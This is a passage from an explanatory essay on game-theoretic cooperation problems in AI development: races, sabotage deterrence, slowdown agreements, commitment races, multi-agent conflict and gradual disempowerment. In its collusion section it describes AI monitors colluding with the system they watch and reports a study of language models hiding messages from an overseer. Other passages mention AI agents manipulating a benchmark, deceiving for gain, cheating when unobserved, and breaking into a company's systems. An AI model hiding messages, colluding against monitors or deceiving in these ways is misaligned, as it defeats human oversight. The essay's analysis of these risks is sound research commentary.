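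Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, as it was for the developers when the winner took everything. With the 60/40 split, the loser got two-thirds as much as the winner, so *e* would be 1/3.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If there are *n* equally careful teams, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

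*s* = μ/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. With five teams, μ = 2 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If *e* falls to 1/3, all five teams take full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

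| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because teams can use it to decide when to take risks. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting corners on safety, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut them too. When all the capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster, while one that is at least 1 ahead can be completely safe. If real developers behaved like this, the narrow gaps between today's leading companies would make a disaster more likely.

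Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but it lowers the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

The model leaves out negotiation, so it doesn't show that secrecy is the best policy. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust, and teams that want to agree on safety standards need to see enough of one another's work to catch cheating. They also suggest reducing enmity by sharing technology or merging projects, which would help in all three cases.

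### Why a laggard might attack first

A state that is falling behind in a race can also attack the leader while it still has a chance of winning.

Two states that agree on who would probably win a war can usually find a deal that both prefer to fighting, and two AIs might do the same by merging. In 1995, Fearon gave several reasons why rational states might fight anyway. One is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it. The political scientist Robert Powell developed this explanation for wars that follow a large, rapid shift in power.

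Suppose a leader and a laggard are competing for a prize worth 1. The laggard has a 50% chance of winning a war today, but only a 5% chance once the leader has better AI. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. If the laggard fights now, its expected payoff is 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4. If it waits, fighting will be worth −0.05, which is worse than surrender, so the leader will be able to offer it almost nothing.

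Each side can expect only 0.4 from a war today, so both would do better if the leader kept 0.55 and gave the laggard 0.45. But once the leader had better AI, it could expect 0.95 − 0.1, or 0.85, from a war, and would no longer be satisfied with 0.55. The laggard expects this, so it attacks now. This can happen even if neither side is mistaken about the other's strength or intentions.

The laggard could never hold on to more than 0.15 later, because the leader could get 0.85 by fighting. The laggard does better by attacking now if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. Here its chance falls by 0.45, and the combined losses are 0.2. If each side's losses were 0.3 instead, the laggard would get only 0.2 by attacking, while the leader could credibly leave it up to 0.35. Nuclear weapons can help keep the peace by making war more destructive.

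The laggard can have reason to attack without being sure that it will lose its position. Suppose the two sides will divide the prize equally unless the leader gains a decisive advantage, in which case the laggard will get nothing. With war costs of 10% of the prize, attacking is better than waiting if the laggard thinks the chance of a decisive advantage is above 20%. With war costs of 30%, the threshold is 60%.

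*Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short post on AI and the balance of power, argues that people will probably recognise a decisive capability only in hindsight. A rival that is behind may therefore wait too long if it waits for proof. If it can see the leader's progress clearly, it can also see when it has little time left to act. If the leader hides its work, the rival may miss its chance to attack, or it may attack a harmless project because it fears the worst.

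Smaller countries can't win the race and probably can't stop it by force, but they can side with a superpower and hope that it wins. For this to work, the superpower has to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a ruinous war. If these have independent chances of 60%, 70% and 80%, the chance of all three is about 34%. Even then, the smaller country faces a commitment problem, because nothing would force its victorious ally to keep its promises.

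### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states could prevent such a shift in power by threatening to sabotage any rival AI project that seems about to give its owner complete dominance. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, but MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds, not on retaliating afterwards.

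A state would start with covert sabotage and could move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. One suggested trigger is an *intelligence recursion*, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. To reduce the danger of escalation, states would discuss their triggers, keep data centres away from cities and allow some inspections.

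If sabotage worked, it would remove the laggard's reason for war. Suppose it lowers each side's payoff by 0.02 and keeps the laggard's chance of winning a war at 50%. If the two then divide the prize equally, the laggard ends up with 0.48, more than the 0.4 it could expect from attacking.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the threat of sabotage would be hard to use. AI is taking over AI research gradually, so there may be no clear point at which to act against a rival. A model trained for ordinary programming may also turn out to be good at AI research. If states wait until AI research is fully automated, they may have very little time to respond. Inspections would help, but MAIM relies partly on the threat of sabotage to get rivals to accept them, and a state can't make a precise threat without knowing what its rival is doing.

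The essay also argues that sabotage is unlikely to do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A developer could restore a damaged model from a backup, or switch off its computers before an attack spread. In the war games the essay describes, the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both projects continued.

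The prospect of delay may not deter a state that expects success to give it control of the world. Suppose a project costs 5 units and is worth 100 if it succeeds. Even if sabotage has a 90% chance of stopping it for good, the project is worth 10 on average, twice what it costs. Sabotage would have to work more than 95% of the time to make the project a bad investment. A state could threaten wider attacks to strengthen deterrence, but that would bring back the danger of war.

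Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is about how hard it is to know when to attack. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and mistake this for a bid for dominance. They might also miss a real bid that depended on a better algorithm rather than more chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many of them in January 2025, even though monitoring should have given some warning.

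Even accurate spying could produce mostly false alarms if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose one in 20 suspicious projects is a real bid. If a spy agency flags 90% of the real bids and 10% of the other projects, about two-thirds of its alarms are false. Arnold adds that a state that expects its rival to make such a mistake may strike first. Spies who monitor a rival's progress can also steal its methods, so the rival has good reason to keep them out.

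In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford questions whether an AI lead would bring dominance, since China might steal American models and would probably keep its nuclear deterrent. If it wouldn't, a country that is behind would have less to fear and less reason to sabotage the leader.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that false alarms and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They cite projections that an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact trigger. For example, American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that limit by shutting down the power grid.

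They think sabotage would be easier than the critics expect. The largest data centres are hard to hide or put underground, many AI companies have poor security, and a few suppliers make most of the equipment. A state could protect its project better, but doing so would slow the project down.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still push the state towards slower and safer methods. That is plausible, but it would achieve much less than preventing a bid for dominance. They hope that MAIM will hold for some years while states develop ways to check one another's compliance. Its success would then depend on an agreement that the states had not yet reached.

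### Plans to slow down together

In the summer of 2026, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter saying that governments should be able to slow AI development and coordinate with one another to do it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed the idea. The letter provides no way to verify or enforce a slowdown. It could still help in a Stag Hunt, where developers mainly need to know that others are willing to be cautious, but in a prisoner's dilemma each developer would still gain by racing.

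The "verified slowdown" that Axios reported is a much more detailed proposal. It comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and compares it with several alternatives:

- *Plan D:* American companies race as fast as they can.
- *Plan C:* They slow down a little for safety but stay ahead of China.
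- *Plan B:* They slow down, and the United States also slows China through export controls, sabotage or military strikes.
- *Plan A:* The two countries agree to develop AI slowly and let each other check.
- *Plan S:* They agree to stop.

Plan C can't gain much time, because the United States would use up its lead, which Kokotajlo puts at about six months. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%.

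In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains how the checks would work. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so the two countries could jointly control where new ones go. They would find most existing chips in huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and trace others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that these methods would locate 98.5% of existing chips. The two countries would then move the chips to data centres that both could inspect.

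Developers would have to publish what they did in the data centres where they trained new models. Other data centres would serve customers privately, but slow connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training. Inspectors might also come from countries such as Singapore and Switzerland. They could count chips and record how they were used, but might still disagree about whether a new line of research was dangerous.

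A country might use its hidden 1.5% of chips to build superintelligence in secret. Kokotajlo guesses that 100 times as much computing power would make AI research about ten times as fast. By the same rule, a project with 1.5% of the chips would work at roughly an eighth of the speed. If going from automated AI research to superintelligence would normally take a year, the secret project would need about eight. The AI Futures Project calculates that it would need more than a decade. But if the normal time is only three months, the secret project would need about two years.

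Critics commenting on the announcement by Kokotajlo's group worry about better algorithms. If researchers published one that made it possible to build superintelligence on modest hardware, tracking the world's large data centres would no longer be enough. One critic wants to restrict the spread of AI research while having Chinese researchers work in American laboratories and American researchers in Chinese ones. But then both governments would know about the new algorithm and could secretly use it. Kokotajlo's group prefers openness because it lets outside scientists find dangerous mistakes, and its plan includes other measures to slow progress in algorithms.

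The plan also includes safeguards in case the deal breaks down. If that happened after the world had built 100 times as many chips, Kokotajlo's rule implies that a year of AI research would take only about five weeks. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would therefore control kill switches that could destroy the chips its rival had added since the deal. As a cruder safeguard, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

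Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that such vulnerable data centres might tempt a country to attack first, or that a country might destroy them in response to a false alarm. He also thinks the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. The first objection is strongest if a country can disable its rival's kill switches before using its own. It would then keep its new chips while the rival lost all of its new ones. If both sets of switches are certain to work, both countries lose their new chips after a first strike, and neither gains much.

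Agreements between rivals often don't last. Alexander notes that the START nuclear treaties held for a few decades before collapsing, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He therefore thinks the United States and China should try to solve the main safety problems within a decade or two. They would keep improving AI during that time, raising the limit on its capability together and pausing at about the level of the best human experts.

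China has an obvious reason to accept such a deal, because it is behind and the deal would keep it from losing. The United States would have to give up a chance to win. In the earlier war example, the leader gets 0.5 from a tie, 0.4 from a war, and almost the whole prize from pulling ahead unopposed. If the United States worried only about an attack, it would prefer the tie only if it thought an attack was more than about 83% likely. If it worried only about losing control of its AI, it would prefer the tie if the race had more than a 50% chance of causing that and the deal had none.

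## Which cooperation problems matter if power stays divided?

The race for a decisive strategic advantage may have no winner. Rivals may defend themselves in time, or agree to develop AI slowly together. Power would then stay divided among many companies, states and AI systems, with no authority above them to settle their disputes.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible failures by the AI systems' goals and by whether people want the systems to cooperate.

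| Failure | The agents' goals | Do people want them to cooperate? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes | Two self-driving cars swerve into each other while trying to avoid a crash |
| Conflict | Different, but with some overlap | Yes | Fishing companies' AI agents empty a shared lake |
| Collusion | Any that let them gain together | No | Shops' pricing programs keep prices high |

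"Conflict" here means any outcome that the agents could have improved for at least one of them without making another worse off, so the term is broader than war.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely: private information, networks that spread faults, selection for harmful traits, unstable feedback between systems that adapt to each other, promises that nobody can trust, abilities or goals that appear only in groups, and security flaws that arise when systems interact. None of the seven requires a misaligned AI, and owners would still have conflicts with each other even if every AI served its owner faithfully.

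Miscoordination is probably the least worrying of the three failures in the long run. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, two AI drivers had to make way for emergency vehicles. One had learned the American rule of pulling over to the right, and the other the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in only two. But agents with the same goal have no reason to lie to each other, so one can announce its plan and the rest can follow. Miscoordination should therefore become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating, but conflict and collusion might not, because better skills also help agents get what they want at someone else's expense.

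### Why capable agents might still fight

Two highly intelligent agents should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to war. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* explains why they might fail, building on Fearon's work on war between states. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities.) Two reasons are private information and the commitment problem that can push a laggard into attacking.

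Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war over it, whoever wins. B may be weak, with a 20% chance of winning, or strong, with a 60% chance, and A doesn't know which. A weak B can expect a net gain of 10 from a war, and a strong B can expect 50. A can offer B 50, which B will accept either way, or 10, which only a weak B will accept.

The high offer guarantees A 50. The low offer leaves it with 90 if B is weak, but leads to a war worth 30 to A if B is strong. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B is weak, the low offer is worth 72 on average. A therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 30% risk of war. This is A's best choice given what it knows, and being more intelligent would change it only if that let A discover how strong B is.

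A strong B wants to prove its strength, but a weak B also has reason to claim that it is strong. Some AI systems have already learned to mislead others for gain. Hammond and colleagues describe a trading program, trained only to make money, that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark.

Peace is easier here when war would be more destructive, as with commitment problems. With war costs of 10, A makes the low offer if it thinks B is more than one-third likely to be weak. With war costs of 30, that threshold rises to two-thirds.

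AIs might be able to prove their strength in ways that people can't. A state that opens its military headquarters to inspectors may also reveal its weaknesses. According to Clifton, two AIs could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report only what the bargain requires. In the example, A would learn B's chance of winning but none of B's military secrets. The AIs could also solve the commitment problem by building a joint successor to enforce their treaty, as the rival systems in *AI 2027* do.

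These solutions may not arrive in time. An AI that spends months making itself easier to inspect may fall behind a rival that spends those months on weapons. Early systems might also be able to start a war before they can redesign themselves or understand each other's inner workings. Even much later, learning how willing a complex AI civilisation is to fight might require simulating all of it, which would take a lot of computing power.

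Conflict between AIs and people could be harder to prevent than conflict among AIs. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that both of these causes of war are especially likely between AIs and people. AI abilities are hard to measure, the systems are hard to interpret, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. The AIs' power may also keep growing, which creates a commitment problem. People also cannot let an AI inspect a copy of their minds, so the best tools for building trust would be available to only one side.

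Some agents may also be spiteful, which would make them accept fewer peaceful deals. Training could produce spite if a developer repeatedly keeps whichever AI scores highest relative to its rivals. An action that lowers the AI's score by one point and its rival's by three improves its relative position by two. Clifton therefore suggests removing training methods that reward spite.

### Commitment races

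An AI that could rewrite its own code might be able to make promises and threats that it could not take back. This would help it keep agreements, but would also be useful in Chicken, the game with the two speeding drivers.

With the earlier payoffs, driving on earns 1 if the other driver swerves and −10 if not, while swerving earns 0 if the other driver swerves and −1 if not. If the other driver drives on with probability *q*, driving on earns (1 − *q*) − 10*q* on average and swerving earns −*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 0.1.

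If neither driver can predict what the other will do, the game has an equilibrium in which each drives on 10% of the time. They then crash in 1% of encounters, so the chance of at least one crash in 100 encounters is 63%. Ten powers form 45 pairs, and if each pair had one such confrontation a year, they would reach 100 encounters in just over two years.

A worse crash would make both drivers more careful. If each lost 100 in a crash instead of 10, each would drive on only 1% of the time, and they would crash in one encounter out of 10,000. But this restraint depends on both still being able to swerve.

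A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. The first to do this gets 1 instead of an average of −0.1. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Kokotajlo argues that this creates a race to make binding commitments as early as possible. The race is dangerous because both drivers might throw out their steering wheels before either sees the other do it.

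This can happen without much recklessness. Suppose an AI can commit now or wait. If it waits and its rival has already committed, it will have to swerve. Otherwise, the two will play the ordinary game. With these payoffs, committing is better if the AI thinks there is less than about an 11% chance that its rival is secretly committing too. If both put the chance at 5%, both will commit and are certain to crash.

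Agents that only want to protect themselves can fall into the same trap. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide to punish any rival that makes unfair demands, but have slightly different ideas of fairness. One judges fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

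These standards can give different answers even in a simple case. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units and get nothing if they fail to agree. A values the units in proportion to their number, while B values them in proportion to the square root of their number. The Nash solution gives A about 67 units, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it about 62. If A has committed to the first and B to the second, A demands 67 and B demands 38, which adds up to 105. They could go to war over the extra five units, each believing that the other is demanding more than its fair share.

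One objection is that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would foresee this problem. Kokotajlo replies that the race rewards agents for committing before they have thought carefully, so an AI may bind itself while it is still much less wise than it will later become. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He answers that people also find it very hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI might only have to change its code, and might also be harder to retaliate against. He is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on them.

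Openness could make these races either safer or more dangerous. Clifton points out in the 2020 research agenda that two countries that watch each other closely are less likely to make incompatible commitments at the same time. But openness also gives them more reason to commit, because a commitment has little influence on a rival that can't see it.

### Programs that can read each other

Commitments can also support cooperation if they depend on what the other side does. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described how two programs could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once by reading each other's code.

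Each program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In the earlier arms race, two states that use this program hold back and get −1 each. If one state switches to any other program, its rival builds, and the state that switched can get at best −2. Neither gains by switching, so the two programs form a *program equilibrium*. Without access to each other's code, both states would have built.

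This program is very brittle, because one extra space in the code is enough to cause an arms race. Companies in different countries are very unlikely to write identical programs. Researchers have studied more flexible programs, which cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. Even then, cooperation is only one possible equilibrium. Two programs that always build are another, since neither gains by holding back against the other.

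It is also hard to verify that a program controls what its owner does. Clifton imagines two robots that read each other's code and then press a button to cooperate or defect. Reading the code helps little unless each robot can check that the other's code controls the finger that presses the button. For a state, what happens between the code's decision and the state's action could involve an army, secret factories and officials who may ignore the AI. Today's language models are also hard to read, because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that even their developers struggle to interpret.

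Conditional promises can make commitment races less dangerous. An AI could commit to attack only if its rival refuses a particular split of the prize, rather than threatening to attack unless the rival gives up all of it. If both commit to the same split, neither has to carry out its threat. But this works only if they choose the same one, and the example with 67 and 38 units shows how easily they might not.

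They could prepare for that failure by adding a fallback bargaining procedure to follow if their demands conflict, and another in case that one fails. In the example, A and B could agree in advance to divide the disputed five units equally. But each might still try to gain by making a more aggressive first demand. And an AI that has already bound itself to fight over any shortfall can't add the fallback later.

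### Making threats less harmful

Better ways to make credible promises also make extortion easier. Hammond and colleagues note that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, would work better if the criminals could guarantee to unlock the files afterwards.

In an example from Clifton's agenda, a target that gives in to a threat loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Once the target has refused, the threatener gains nothing by going ahead. The target can therefore refuse and expect the threatener to back down, unless the threatener has committed itself to carrying out the threat.

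A threatener that has bound itself to punish any refusal expects to profit if the target's chance of giving in is above two in seven. A target that could prove it almost never gives in would be safe from a threatener that understood this. But if the threatener binds itself to punish refusal at the same time as the target binds itself to refuse, both lose.

*Surrogate goals* are a proposed way to make such failures harmless. The target builds an AI that responds to a threat to cause some unimportant event, such as a computer simulation of clouds (Clifton's example), exactly as it would to a threat against something its owner cares about. If simulating clouds is slightly easier for the threatener than doing real harm, it will threaten to simulate clouds instead.

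Suppose the target gives in half the time. With an ordinary threat, it loses 7.5 on average. With the surrogate goal, it still loses 5 when it gives in but nothing when it refuses, so its average loss is 2.5. The threatener does about as well as before, so the proposal doesn't stop extortion, but the threatener has no reason to resist it. The threatener does have to believe that the AI will give in as often to avoid simulated clouds as it would under an ordinary threat.

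Surrogate goals are an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk), values these changes because they can reduce the harm from conflict without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement about what is fair. But AIs or their owners might not adopt them, and an early commitment of the wrong kind could rule them out. They may also be hard to find. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, show that even deciding whether such an improvement exists is computationally hard in some settings, although efficient methods exist in others.

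### When cooperation is the problem

In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, the police question two suspects separately and hope that each will betray the other. If the suspects find a way to trust each other, they do better and the police do worse. People may sometimes be in the position of the police, worse off when AI systems cooperate with each other.

Petrol stations in Germany, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, already provide an example. In research that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with more than one. The algorithms had apparently learned that undercutting each other was unprofitable. Their owners may never have asked them to collude, and the algorithms did not need to exchange messages.

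But strange prices don't always mean collusion. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until the price of a biology textbook reached $24 million. This didn't help the sellers profit at readers' expense, since nobody was likely to buy the book at that price.

Collusion would matter far more if AI systems were supposed to keep each other under control. Many plans for safe AI have one system check another's work. Suppose three AI monitors each miss 10% of another system's dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. If the monitors have agreed to help the system, all of its dangerous actions get past them, and adding more monitors of the same kind may not help.

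The systems might also hide messages in ordinary text (*steganography*). In a 2024 study by Motwani and colleagues, one language model tried to send another a secret while an equally capable overseer model watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5 and 16% for Mixtral, while the much older GPT-2 could not do it. Nobody had trained the models for this, and they did better when sender and receiver shared knowledge that the overseer lacked. GPT-4 usually failed, but the task was hard, and much more capable models now exist.

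An overseer could reword every message before passing it on, which would destroy many hidden codes. But research on watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-written text, suggests that some survive rewording. One cruder method, for markets, is to let sellers change prices only in large steps, which makes it harder for them to settle on a high price together.

Human societies have other ways to fight collusion, including fines, audits and leniency for cartel members who report it. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion among language models, discusses work by Idowu and colleagues on adapting these methods to AI. It is hard to tell which of many interacting systems is responsible, and a fine or ban does little to deter an agent that can return as a new copy under another name. There is also no settled way to distinguish harmful collusion from useful cooperation.

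That last problem is particularly awkward because AIs that can read each other's code, keep binding promises and exchange information privately are less likely to go to war with each other but more able to act together against people. A world of many AIs could therefore be peaceful and still be bad for humans.

### How competition could crowd out people

People could also lose out without any war, threat or secret agreement. AI systems that reinvest all their income may outgrow those that spend some of it on helping people. Bostrom described this danger in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). If art, play and friendship do not help agents compete, agents that give them up may eventually replace those that keep them. He thought that even consciousness might disappear if systems without it could do the same work with fewer resources.

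The economist Robin Hanson reached a related conclusion about human minds copied onto computers. If anyone can make another copy of a skilled worker, wages should fall until they barely cover the computing power needed to run one. Suppose this computing power costs $1 an hour. A copy that wants $1.10, so that it can spend a little time not working, will lose its job to one that accepts $1. Hanson did not consider this a disaster, because he thought many of the copies would still have lives worth living.

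Dan Hendrycks applied the idea to AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection requires that systems differ, that new ones inherit traits from old ones, and that some traits help a system spread. AI meets all three conditions, because developers copy successful systems and customers abandon ones that perform badly. Hendrycks expects this to favour systems that pursue their own spread and deceive people when deception helps them. But customers and regulators also influence which systems spread, and they can make honesty an advantage instead.

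The argument also assumes that an agent has to spend on its values now. An AI that wants to help people could instead reinvest all its income for 500 years and help them afterwards, growing as fast as any rival until then. People who needed help in the meantime would get nothing, and if competition never eases, the AI could never start helping without falling behind.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has described how competition among companies could end in disaster even if no company or AI sets out to harm anyone. In his story, companies hand more and more decisions to AI because those that do so grow faster. The automated companies trade mainly with one another and become too complex for people to understand. Their boards cannot slow them down without losing business. Eventually, industry uses up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and clean water. Stopping one company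 would make little difference, since others would take over its business.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains why existing institutions might not prevent this. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did almost all the work, those institutions could neglect people without weakening themselves.

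Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would quickly leave it short of money. If those taxes supplied only 2% and AI companies supplied most of the rest, the government could ignore the strikers but would have to keep the companies satisfied. The companies could use their influence to change the laws, leaving people with even less power to protect their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues think that people's loss of influence over the economy, politics and culture would reinforce itself in this way, with losses in each area adding to losses in the others, and might become irreversible.

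People would still have votes, property and, at least for a while, control of the police and the army. They could use these to tax AI companies and guarantee everyone an income before their bargaining power disappeared. But a country that did so might grow more slowly than its rivals. Gradual disempowerment is therefore partly a social dilemma among states, and they could all lose even if none of them gained a decisive advantage.

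### When competition rewards cooperation

Competition can destroy values, but it also helped create the ones people have now. Humans evolved under severe competition, yet they care about friends, punish cheats and help strangers. A group that cooperates can defeat a larger number of individuals fighting alone, so kindness and a sense of fairness can help people compete. Anger may help too, because it makes people willing to punish those who exploit others.

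Many kinds of competitor can survive even fierce competition. Plankton compete for the same sunlight and nutrients, but the ocean contains a great many species of them. When one type becomes common, others can gain by specialising against it. If AI systems behaved similarly, a world of many AIs might stay varied, and some of those AIs might hold values that people would recognise.

Cooperation is easiest to sustain when agents expect to meet again. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, an agent gets −1 a round if both cooperate, 0 if it defects while the other cooperates, and −2 if both defect. An agent playing tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against such an agent, cooperating is the best response if there is at least a 50% chance of another round after each one.

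That figure assumes agents recognise each other. Suppose an AI that cheats has an even chance each time of coming back under a new name, with a clean reputation. If other agents permanently defect against cheats they recognise, cooperation is now worthwhile only when the chance of another round is at least two-thirds. Hammond and colleagues therefore suggest giving AI agents unique identifiers, so that a cheat would keep its bad reputation.

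Agents must also be roughly equal in power, or the strongest can take what it wants without fear of punishment. AIs might be roughly equal to one another, but people might not be equal to them if AI systems thought thousands of times faster and produced almost everything. A society of AIs could develop honesty, friendship and fair dealing without extending any of it to humans, just as human societies have often cooperated well internally while mistreating outsiders.

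Very capable AIs may also have less need for values of this kind. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they cannot work out the consequences of every theft. An AI that could reliably predict when cheating would go unnoticed might behave well for years and then cheat once, when it mattered most. But if AIs could read each other's intentions, they might not be able to cheat at all.

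### Games played by language models

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents behave in social dilemmas. Most of the experiments that Hammond and colleagues describe date from 2023 and 2024, so they tested models much weaker than today's.

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on sharing a fishing lake, a pasture and the right to pollute. If the agents took too much, the resource collapsed. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. Five fishers can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tonnes at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, which is less than the 60 they take each month.

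Even the most advanced models in the study kept the resource alive in only 54% of cases. When one agent began to take more, the others often did the same, which sped up the collapse. Some of these failures may have come from poor planning, which better models could avoid. Others may have come from distrust, which better planning could make worse, because a model may notice sooner that the other agents are about to exhaust the resource.

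Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a repeated social dilemma over several generations, in which new agents could inherit the strategies of the most successful old ones. Groups of Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. Groups of OpenAI's GPT-4 started at around 70% and then declined, while groups of Google's Gemini often stayed below 60%. Hammond and colleagues conclude that a model's dispositions matter as well as its capability, since the three models had started with similar abilities. The result comes from only five runs per model, but it supports both sides of the argument about competition, because the same kind of selection preserved cooperation among Claude agents and eroded it among GPT-4 agents.

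Experience does not reliably make models more cooperative. Fu and colleagues (2023) had language models negotiate with each other repeatedly while criticising their own performance, and the models became more aggressive bargainers. In a 2024 simulation by Rivera and colleagues, language models controlled eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated conflicts to some degree, and arms races developed even when the countries started on neutral terms.

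These games can show that a problem occurs, but they are poor evidence of how often it would occur among more capable systems. The models had nothing real at stake, and small changes in instructions can alter how a language model plays. Vallinder and Hughes also studied groups in which every agent ran on the same model, whereas rival companies and states would probably use different ones. How much cooperation is enough depends on the stakes. A group that cooperates 90% of the time can do very well in a game about sharing points. In Chicken, drivers who swerved 90% of the time still crashed in one encounter out of 100, which would be far too often if each crash were a war.

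## What cooperation problems would remain under a singleton?

A singleton would still have parts, and those parts might conflict. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might use evolutionary methods to make the agents inside it more varied, if variety served its goals. A good singleton might also maintain several different societies, so that if one stagnated, the others could show it an alternative. Either choice would bring back some of the dilemmas that a more uniform world avoids.

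Even a singleton consisting of one AI would probably run as a very large number of copies, because it would have many jobs to do at once. Whether the copies would have a cooperation problem depends mostly on each copy's goals.

### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two copies of an AI share a data centre. Each can leave spare computing power for the other or take it, with the same payoffs as in the earlier arms race between two states.

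| Choices | Payoff to A if it cares only about itself | Payoff to A if it cares about both copies' work |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | −1 | −2 |
| Only A grabs | 0 | −3 |
| Only B grabs | −3 | −3 |
| Both grab | −2 | −4 |

If each copy cares about the total, A does better by sharing, whether B shares or grabs. Sharing gives a total of −2 rather than −3 if B shares, and −3 rather than −4 if B grabs. The same is true for B, so there is no dilemma.

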